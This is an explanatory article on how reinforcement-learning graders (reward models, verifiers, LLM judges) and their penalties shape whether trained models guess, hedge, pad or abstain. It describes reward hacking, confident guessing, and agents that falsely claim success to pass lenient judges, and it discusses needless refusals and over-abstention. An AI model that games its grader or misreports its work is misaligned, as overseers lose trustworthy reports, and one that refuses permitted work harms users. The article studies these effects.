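# How grader strictness shapes hedging, verbosity and risk-taking in trained models

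## How graders train models and what strictness means

A large language model picks up most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to give useful answers. Much of this later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a short program, a neural network or another language model. Its marking scheme strongly influences what the trained model does when it is unsure. Under some schemes the model learns to guess, and under others it learns to say "I don't know", sometimes to questions it could have answered.

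People call a grader "strict" for several different reasons, and these have different effects on the model.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy. One round of training goes like this:

1. The training program picks a prompt, e.g. "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?"
2. The policy writes several answers. Its choice of words is partly random, so the answers differ, and some may be right while others are wrong.
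3. The grader gives each answer a number, the reward.
4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers like the better-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the worse-scoring ones less so.

The program repeats this over many prompts and often returns to the same ones. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training on questions with checkable answers can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same data, compared with one or two in ordinary fine-tuning. A small quirk in the marking scheme therefore affects the policy many times.

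Rewards also work only on answers the policy already produces. If none of its sampled answers to a prompt is "I don't know", even a large reward for that answer has no effect.

### Three kinds of grader

A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people pick. Lambert's example is an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no single correct text, so someone has to weigh clarity, accuracy and completeness. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward model therefore reflects what the people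 making the comparisons tended to favour, with no built-in line between right and wrong and no set penalty for an error.

A verifier is a program that checks an answer against a reference or a test. For the question about primes, it extracts the final number and gives 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs the code on test cases. Even a verifier can be more or less strict. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one set of questions and, for others, a mathematics checker that accepts any equivalent expression. If the reference answer is "1/2", exact matching rejects "0.5", but the mathematics checker accepts it.

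An LLM judge is a language model with written grading instructions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The judge compares each answer with a reference and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Wei and colleagues checked 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on two. SimpleQA is a test, but developers also use this kind of judge to supply rewards in training. Some judges are given no reference answer and rely on knowledge from their own training. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares several of these across 814 training runs on two small models. Each judge returned a probability that the answer was correct, and a cut-off turned that probability into a pass or a fail.

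For longer tasks, the judge often works through a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria, usually weighted. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its criteria include exactly five artefacts, a different culture and period for each, and engaging language. If these had weights of 3, 3 and 1, a lively answer with five artefacts, two of them Egyptian, would score 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 out of 7.

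All of these graders are stand-ins for what people want. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe them as lossy compression because they reduce many qualities to one number, so a good answer and a bad one can get the same score. Reward hacking occurs when training produces answers that score higher without being better.

### From scores to updates

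Many of the experiments on grader strictness use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, and the difference is the answer's advantage. A positive advantage makes answers of that kind more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

A group of four answers to a factual question might contain one right answer, two that say "I don't know" and one wrong answer. The grader scores them 1, 0, 0 and −1. The mean is 0, so the advantages equal the scores. The standard version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.71, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This division also makes the weight of a penalty vary from group to group.

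If the grader gives the wrong answer 0 instead of −1, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and the mean is 0.25. Before any division, the right answer gets +0.75 and the other three get −0.25 each. Training now discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as the wrong answer, even though the grader deducts nothing for abstaining.

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Coarse verdicts make these ties more common. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that return true or false with judges that give a score from 0 to 10. The finer scores produced fewer ties in all eight settings and a better model after training in 10 of 16 matched comparisons. This modest advantage was most consistent with the more capable judge.

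### What the policy may learn

Simple right-or-wrong marking encourages confident guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They compare this to students guessing in an exam where a blank earns nothing. They also imagine two otherwise identical models, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. If both know 60 answers out of 100 and one guess in ten is right, the honest model scores 60 and the guesser scores 64. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 28 while the honest model's stays at 60.

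Readers can't rely on the wording to spot such guesses. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so hedging was a weak sign of error.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes abstention, which is declining to answer because one does not know, from refusal, which is declining because the answer might do harm. The two can look alike ("I can't help with that"), but a grader should judge an abstention by what the policy knows and a refusal by what was requested. The older survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention more broadly, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals over harm, so "abstention rates" from different papers may not measure the same thing.

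A hedged response still gives an answer, but it weakens the commitment ("probably 1912") or offers several candidates ("1912 or 1913"). Hedging can be hard to tell from abstention in practice. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had SimpleQA's judge grade each answer ten times, with more randomness in its output, and then read the answers whose grades varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were a recurring type. For example, one question asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but a model replied at some length that it was a very long time and that the show gave no exact number.

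Length inflation occurs when answers get longer without a matching gain in quality. Lambert lists verbosity, uninformative hedging and needless refusals among the signs that training has optimized too hard for an imperfect reward. In one well-known case of needless refusal, a chatbot declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone for such cases, since the developers' data guidelines and the deployed product's instructions also contributed.

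### Four meanings of "strict"

Strictness can mean how heavily a grader penalizes wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the penalty λ is the number of points a wrong answer loses. Plain right-or-wrong marking has λ = 0. Wei and colleagues suggest a penalty as an alternative way to report SimpleQA results. At λ = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it attempts are right, and none of the models they tested achieved this. Each penalty also implies an answering threshold. When the probability of being right is above this threshold, answering scores better on average than abstaining.

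Strictness can also refer to the grader's mistakes. The false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers that a grader passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of right answers that it fails. The written penalty doesn't determine either rate. If λ is 1 but the grader passes half of all wrong answers, a wrong answer earns (1 − 1)/2 = 0 on average, the same as "I don't know", as if there were no penalty.

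Yue and Vance show how much this matters by keeping the rewards fixed and changing only the judge's cut-off. At the default cut-off, one of their judges passed 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything. They then raised the cut-off until the judge passed only 35%. An answer now needed a probability above 0.98 to pass, so "Rome" failed as the capital of the Roman Republic with 0.96. After training with this stricter judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model said "I don't know" for 98% of the former-state capitals it had known before. Blocking those words restored nearly all the right answers, so the model had not forgotten them.

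In some settings, most judges tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents that operate computers, found that two-thirds of all errors were unfinished tasks passed as finished. The wording of a rubric can also change many verdicts. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), switching the rubric from strict to lenient wording reversed between 32% and 70.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe".

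A grading scheme also has to set rewards for outcomes between right and wrong. Yue and Vance give 1 for an accepted answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a rejected answer. Subtracting 0.5 from each reward and doubling the result gives 1, 0 and −1, which is a penalty of 1 for errors. The subtraction leaves every advantage unchanged, and the doubling only changes the scale. So with just three outcomes, raising the reward for abstaining is equivalent to raising the penalty for errors. This equivalence fails once a policy can hedge or answer in part, because someone has to decide how to score those answers. SimpleQA's judge marks an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference, even when the contradiction is hedged. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instructs the judge to ignore linguistic cues, so adding "probably" should not affect the grade.

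A grader can be severe about facts but easily swayed by length or style. Yue and Vance trained models with a grader that rewarded long answers, and in all 8 runs the models also wrote longer answers to new questions, but very little of what their graders rewarded about single facts carried over. Longer answers are not always worse. With another of their graders, the Llama model's answers to one set of questions doubled in length, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it used to get wrong. A grader that favours length may be rewarding padding or useful detail, and the score alone does not show which.

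### One question, five answers

SimpleQA includes a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's football World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst. As an illustration, two invented graders score five invented replies. The lenient grader gives 1 to any reply that contains the right name, takes nothing off for errors and adds 0.2 for a full paragraph. The harsh grader takes off 1 for any wrong name, even next to the right one, gives 0.5 for a correct but hedged answer and ignores length. The advantages below are not divided by the standard deviation.

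| Reply | Lenient: reward | Lenient: advantage | Harsh: reward | Harsh: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst." | 1 | +0.36 | 1 | +1.1 |
| "Probably Wout Weghorst, but I'm not certain." | 1 | +0.36 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| "Wout Weghorst or Virgil van Dijk." | 1 | +0.36 | −1 | −0.9 |
| A confident paragraph about van Dijk's goal | 0.2 | −0.44 | −1 | −0.9 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | −0.64 | 0 | +0.1 |

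Both graders rank the plain right answer first, though the lenient one ties it with two other replies. The graders differ more on replies a policy might give when it is unsure. The lenient grader scores a reply that names two players as high as the right answer, and it scores a fluent false paragraph above an honest "I don't know", which comes last. The harsh grader ranks "I don't know" third, and training mildly reinforces it, while the reply with two names ranks joint last.

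The penalty for wrong answers alone explains why the advantage of "I don't know" changes sign. If the harsh grader gave wrong answers 0 instead of −1 and was otherwise unchanged, the mean reward would rise from −0.1 to 0.3. The advantage of "I don't know" would then fall from +0.1 to −0.3, and training would discourage it again.

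## Setting the penalty for a wrong answer

The penalty λ determines how likely an answer has to be right before it scores better than "I don't know". A developer can calculate this threshold before training, or choose a threshold first and calculate the penalty from it. Both calculations assume that the grader never passes a wrong answer or fails a right one.

### The answering threshold

Suppose the policy's answer to a question has probability q of being right. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, the average reward for answering is

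q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−λ) = q − λ(1 − q).

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when q − λ(1 − q) > 0. Collecting the terms in q gives (1 + λ)q > λ, or

q > λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering threshold | Average reward for an answer 60% likely to be right | Average reward for an answer 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 |
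| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalties grow quickly near certainty. A 95% threshold needs λ = 19, and a 99% threshold needs λ = 99.

The threshold applies to each question separately, so a policy with a positive total score may still be answering questions it should skip. Suppose λ = 3 and a test has 50 questions that the policy always gets right and 50 that it gets right 60% of the time. If it answers all of them, it earns 50 points on the first half and loses 30 on the second, for a total of 20. If it abstained on the second half, it would score 50.

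The rule is much older than language models. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. The system rejects the case if the probability of the most likely class is below a threshold, which depends on the relative penalties for errors and rejections. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer cases. With the rewards used here, abstaining earns 1 point less than a right answer, and an error earns 1 + λ points less. The highest acceptable chance of error is the ratio of these losses, 1/(1 + λ), so q must be at least λ/(1 + λ).

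*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops being optimal when the probability estimates contain errors. For example, suppose λ = 3 and a policy behaves as if its answers were 85% likely to be right when the true figure is 65%. Answering appears to gain 0.4 points on average but actually loses 0.4.

### Credit for abstaining

Some graders deduct nothing for errors and instead give t points for abstaining, as Yue and Vance do with t = 0.5. Answering then earns q on average, so it pays when q > t. The rescaling that turned their credit into a penalty of 1 works for any t below 1:

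| | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| After subtracting t | 1 − t | 0 | −t |
| After dividing by 1 − t | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) |

A credit of t for abstaining is therefore equivalent to a penalty of λ = t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A credit of 0.75 corresponds to a penalty of 3, and a credit of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the *Nature* version of the hallucination paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses credits because they are easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, a guess is worth making when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

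The two forms can still train differently because the gaps between their rewards differ in size. At t = 0.9, a right answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one in the first row and 10 points more in the last. Standard GRPO cancels this difference when it divides by the group's standard deviation, but without that division larger gaps produce larger updates. He, He and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, where they trained one model on many thresholds at once. Prompts with high thresholds could dominate the updates and make training unstable on the last row's scale, while the middle row's smaller scale gave the model more trouble learning when to abstain. They started with the large scale and moved gradually to the small one.

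### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

At λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so a guess can never score worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better. In a general-audience summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues note that guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. On average, that guess gains about 0.003 points with no penalty and loses about 0.99 points with a penalty of 1.

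This holds for any question with a finite list of plausible answers, one of which is right. At least one answer on the list must have a probability above zero, so giving the most probable one beats abstaining. Using a search engine doesn't change the incentive if the model is still unsure afterward.

Kalai and colleagues argue in the September 2025 preprint that most influential benchmarks have this flaw. They examined ten from popular leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests. The exception was WildBench, where an LLM judge scores replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might still score poorly there, since the rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

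The argument is that benchmark scores affect models indirectly, without updating their parameters, because developers choose data, architectures and training methods partly by their effect on scores. A change that makes a model admit uncertainty can then look like a step backwards. The sample is small and dates from mid-2025, and one of the leaderboards it drew on belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests do accept "I don't know".

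Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating a confidence target in each question. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. They suggest targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, with 0 meaning "make your best guess". (The preprint lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the target makes the grading fair even if the target is arbitrary, and a single model could do best at every target. If the target is hidden, the penalty determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher.

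The *Nature* paper tests this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. On the ordinary questions, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (e.g. from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro), so a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would discourage it. With a stated target equivalent to a penalty of 1, the precaution raised every model's score (e.g. from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5).

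The penalty probably matters more here than the announcement. When the researchers scored answers to the ordinary questions with a penalty of 1, the precaution again raised all four scores. Stating the target did help the models without the precaution, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. The paper also reports a benefit at a penalty of zero, but in that case the models picked the better of their two answers and did not abstain.

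### Penalties in exams

Many exams for people have used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues list the Indian JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests in the United States, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. The classic correction for a question with k options is to deduct 1/(k − 1) points for a wrong answer. A blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so its average score is

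1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 0.

The deduction is a quarter of a point with five options and a third with four. This is a mild penalty. Putting λ = 1/(k − 1) into the threshold formula gives 1/k, so answering a five-option question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%.

A student who can rule out one of the five options has a 25% chance of guessing correctly from the rest, and gains 1/16 of a point on average by doing so. A cautious student who leaves such questions blank will score about one point lower for every 16 of them than an equally knowledgeable student who guesses, so the exam partly measures willingness to take risks.

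The SAT dropped its deduction for wrong answers in the redesign that took effect in spring 2016. Education Week (2014) reported that the aim was to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies". The College Board, which runs the test, called the new scheme "rights-only scoring". The same redesign cut the answer options from five to four.

Language models can also be too cautious. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 on four-option questions and told them the scoring rule. One rule awarded 1 point for a right answer and deducted nothing for a wrong one, so declining to answer had no advantage. The models still declined some of the GPQA questions. Another generous rule awarded 8 points for a right answer and deducted 1 for a wrong one. Under that rule, the average GPQA score was slightly lower when the models knew the rule (0.400) than when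 they did not (0.410).

The exam formula isn't much use for setting λ on open questions. It is meant to cancel the benefit of blind guessing, and with 365 possible birthdays it gives a penalty of only 1/364. Exams can also be lenient because people rarely act on a student's wrong answer, whereas they do act on answers from language models. The harm from errors is therefore a better basis for the penalty.

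### One penalty for many uses

The harm from a wrong answer varies a lot. The *Nature* paper contrasts an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, and consider it impractical to work out for a general benchmark. Stating the target in the prompt avoids this problem if the model adjusts to the target.

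An earlier attempt to train this ability failed. According to He and colleagues, the researchers put randomly chosen targets in the prompts and set the penalties to match, but the model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed with the target. He and colleagues blame much of this on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group with two wrong answers and two abstentions, the rewards are −λ, −λ, 0 and 0, so the mean is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, whatever the value of λ.

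The same thing happens in any group with only two different rewards. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. With a fixed penalty too, raising λ from 1 to 9 may leave the advantages in most groups unchanged.

He and colleagues removed the division, rescaled the rewards as described above and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate across eight benchmarks increased from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered increased from about 68% to 81%. One model can therefore learn to respond to different targets, but at the highest target its accuracy was still about nine points short. Users rarely state a target, so the developer still has to choose a default.

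### Whether models follow the arithmetic

An ideal test-taker would follow the threshold, but a neural network may not. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, and let them abstain. The models answered almost every question, even when their stated confidence was too low to justify answering at that penalty. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

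They then enforced the threshold outside the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at least λ/(1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score for abstaining on every question, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

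Difficulty with expected values doesn't seem to be the main reason models answer when they should decline. In one test by Wu and colleagues, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so declining was always best. The models declined only 6–42% of the GPQA questions, but they declined 93–99% of the time when given the same payoffs as a plain gamble, with no question to answer. Using separate prompts for the answer, the confidence estimate and the final decision helped, raising GPT-4o's GPQA score from −3.21 to −0.05 when the penalty was 8.

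The four models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the stated target rose, but not enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so it is hard to say why models adjusted in one and barely adjusted in the other.

All these experiments gave a scoring rule to models that were already trained. In reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't have to calculate anything. If answers to a certain kind of question lose more points than they gain, training tends to make the policy abstain more often on those questions, as long as it sometimes abstains and can distinguish them from others. He and colleagues describe the threshold as idealized behaviour that a trained policy isn't guaranteed to match. It is a reasonable starting point for choosing λ, but the developer has to test the trained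 model to find its actual threshold.

### Choosing λ from real costs

The following example uses invented figures. A company is training a model to answer customers' questions about warranties. A right answer costs the company nothing. If the model abstains, an employee answers instead, which costs $4. A wrong answer costs $40 on average in refunds and complaints.

A right answer saves $4 compared with abstaining, and a wrong one costs $36 more. The penalty is the extra cost divided by the saving, so λ = 36/4 = 9 and the confidence threshold for answering is 90%. At that threshold, an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, so its expected cost is 0.1 × $40 = $4, the same as abstaining.

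The company could also have someone check each answer before it goes out. Suppose a check costs $1, catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. When the checker catches an error, an employee writes the reply for the usual $4. The average cost of a wrong answer is then $1 + 0.8 × $4 + 0.2 × $40 = $12.20.

| | No check | Every answer checked |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $0 | $1 |
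| Abstention | $4 | $4 |
| Wrong answer | $40 | $12.20 |
| Penalty λ | 36/4 = 9 | 8.20/3 ≈ 2.7 |
| Answering threshold | 90% | 73% |

Checking lets the company have the model answer more questions, because most mistakes are caught before they reach a customer. If the company later drops the checks to save money, a model trained at λ = 2.7 will answer too often when it is unsure.

If the company has a reliable estimate of q for each answer, it can spend less by checking only some answers instead of all of them. An unchecked answer costs $40 × (1 − q) on average, and a checked one costs $1 + $11.20 × (1 − q). These are equal when q is about 96.5%. The cheapest policy is therefore to send answers with q above 96.5% straight to the customer, check those between 73% and 96.5%, and have staff handle the rest.

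The cost figures will be rough, but the threshold is less sensitive to them than the penalty λ is. Without checks, if an error costs $80 instead of the estimated $40, λ rises from 9 to 19 but the threshold rises only from 90% to 95%. The cost of an abstention may be harder to estimate, since some customers will stop using an assistant that keeps passing them on to staff. If losing those customers raises the cost to $8, with errors still at $40, λ falls to 4 and the threshold to 80%.

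## Measuring how strict the grader is in practice

A penalty of 3 puts the answering threshold at 75% only if the grader makes no mistakes. Before training starts, a developer can measure how often the grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones, then use those rates to calculate the threshold the policy will actually face.

### Auditing the grader

An audit compares the grader's verdicts with trusted labels on a sample of answers. The answers should come from the policy itself, because a grader's error rates depend on whose work it is grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared three LLM judges' verdicts with test results for code fixes from 35 configurations of a coding agent on 250 software issues. The judges passed a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents. When Li used the judges' error rates on one version of the agent to correct a comparison between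 that version and the next, the error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grader errors and recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They cite a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

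The correctness labels need checking too. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, and reported that the models often rejected correct code. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the study with six newer models and found that the released checking code for one benchmark never ran its tests. On programs that passed a stricter check, the newer models still appeared to reject 10.6% of correct code. Farrag then compared the disputed programs with their requirements and found that many were faulty. Correcting the labels lowered the false-reject rate to 3.7%.

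That search concentrated on programs the judges had rejected, so it could have missed faulty programs that every judge passed. A developer should also recheck some answers where the grader and the label agree.

For *OSReward*, three people independently labelled each recording of an agent using a computer, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Labelling and rechecking took about 800 hours and produced 1,019 usable recordings.

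The developer then calculates the false-accept and false-reject rates separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of either error. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically passed more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would be 91% accurate, slightly below the 92.5% it would score by passing everything.

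Some graders are too strict and reject correct work. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) compared the tests that 12 configurations of coding agents wrote to check software fixes. The configuration that caught the most wrong fixes (89%) accepted only half of the correct ones.

The sample must include enough right and wrong answers. If a policy gets 180 of 200 answers right, only 20 remain for estimating the false-accept rate, and an estimate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. With 200 wrong answers, the margin is about 7 points. These margins assume independent errors, but graders often make the same mistake on several answers to one question, so it helps to sample many questions.

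### The effective threshold

The earlier threshold formula extends to an imperfect grader. The calculation below is an illustration, not an experimental result. Let f be the false-accept rate and m the false-reject rate. A right answer passes with probability 1 − m and otherwise loses λ points, so it earns on average

(1 − m) − λm.

A wrong answer earns on average

f − λ(1 − f).

An answer with probability q of being right beats abstaining when

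q[(1 − m) − λm] + (1 − q)[f − λ(1 − f)] > 0.

Collecting the terms in q and dividing by 1 + λ gives

q > (λ/(1 + λ) − f) / (1 − f − m),

as long as the grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones.

Suppose the penalty λ is 3 and the grader passes half of all wrong answers but never fails a right one. A right answer then earns 1, and a wrong one earns an average of 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.50, which is what a perfect grader would produce with a penalty of 1.

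If the grader instead fails a fifth of right answers and never passes a wrong one, a right answer earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, while a wrong one still loses 3. The threshold rises to 3/3.2, or about 0.94.

Larger error rates can remove the threshold. When the false-accept rate f reaches λ/(1 + λ), answering scores at least as well as abstaining on average, even if the answer is certain to be wrong. Abstaining on every question becomes the best strategy when the false-reject rate m reaches 1/(1 + λ), which is only 10% at λ = 9.

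The two kinds of error cancel when f = λm, and the threshold stays where the developer intended. At λ = 3, passing 30% of wrong answers offsets failing 10% of right ones. The same grader can therefore be too lenient when the penalty is low and too harsh when it is high.

### Which way graders lean

Programs that match answers against a reference tend to be harsh, because they reject correct answers in unexpected formats. LLM judges more often pass wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues compared two graders on a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of right answers and passed no wrong ones, while an LLM verifier failed 16.2% of right answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula above, the threshold at λ = 3 is nearly the same for both (84% for the checker and 82% for the LLM verifier), but the LLM verifier separates right answers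 from wrong ones much less well. At λ = 9, abstaining on every question would score best under either grader.

*OSReward* tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents. Each judge saw the last five screenshots along with the agent's written reasoning and actions, and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Across all judges, wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly failed ones by three to one. Every judge's most common error was passing unfinished work, though a few judges were strict overall.

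This is probably because the judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed only 5–7%. An agent that failed but claimed success could therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots showed the failure.

The table below puts five of these judges' error rates into the formula, as if each judge were grading an agent that could earn 0 by saying it couldn't complete the task.

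| Judge | Accuracy | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Threshold at λ = 1 | Threshold at λ = 3 | Threshold at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 11.1% | 8.9% | 49% | 80% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 12.8% | 19.1% | 55% | 91% | Never answer |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 26.0% | 4.5% | 35% | 71% | 92% |
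| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 31.0% | 3.2% | 29% | 67% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 53.7% | 0.2% | Always answer | 46% | 79% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differ by about one point in accuracy but by 20 points in threshold at λ = 3. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the study, is close to neutral at λ = 1 but too harsh at λ = 9. GPT-4o passes almost a third of failed runs, but its errors nearly cancel at λ = 9.

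These thresholds also depend on the tasks. On a subset of 284 difficult recordings, Claude Opus 4.8 marked 30% of successful runs as failures, so at λ = 3 an agent would do best to never claim success. GPT-4o marked 83% of failed runs as successes, so the agent would do best to always claim success.

Judges of code vary just as widely. On short programs with clear requirements, Farrag's judges passed only about 1% of faulty programs and were slightly harsh. On harder programming problems, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 26% of wrong programs and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model passed 60%. Farrag used newer models, so the difficulty of the problems may not explain the whole difference.

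Graders have even more room for leniency when they judge quality. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that used up memory until it crashed. A human expert gave its robustness 1 out of 5, but the LLM judge gave it 4 and praised its conventional style. The judge also gave 4 to a library that silently discarded every error, and described its error handling as defensive.

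### Example answers in the judge's prompt

Developers often show a judge a few graded answers before asking it to grade new ones. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples changes the judge's leniency. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged answers to questions about short videos, with four examples in its prompt. One set of examples had one acceptance and three rejections, two sets had two of each, and another had three acceptances and one rejection.

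Only the examples changed while the answers stayed the same. For each of two datasets, two people labelled 200 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and another language model settled their disagreements.

| Accepted examples | Judge's pass rate, NExT-QA | Judge's pass rate, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
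| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The skew towards acceptance raised the judge's pass rate to 29.5 points above the human consensus on one dataset and 19.5 points on the other. The equal skew towards rejection didn't lower the pass rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards acceptance, so the accepted examples reinforced this tendency while the rejected ones had to overcome it, but they did not measure this directly.

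The evidence for the asymmetry is limited because the study used one judge and one set of examples skewed in each direction. The acceptance-heavy set also contained a different mix of question types, although the pass rate varied by only about nine points between types. A stronger skew towards rejection might still make a judge harsher.

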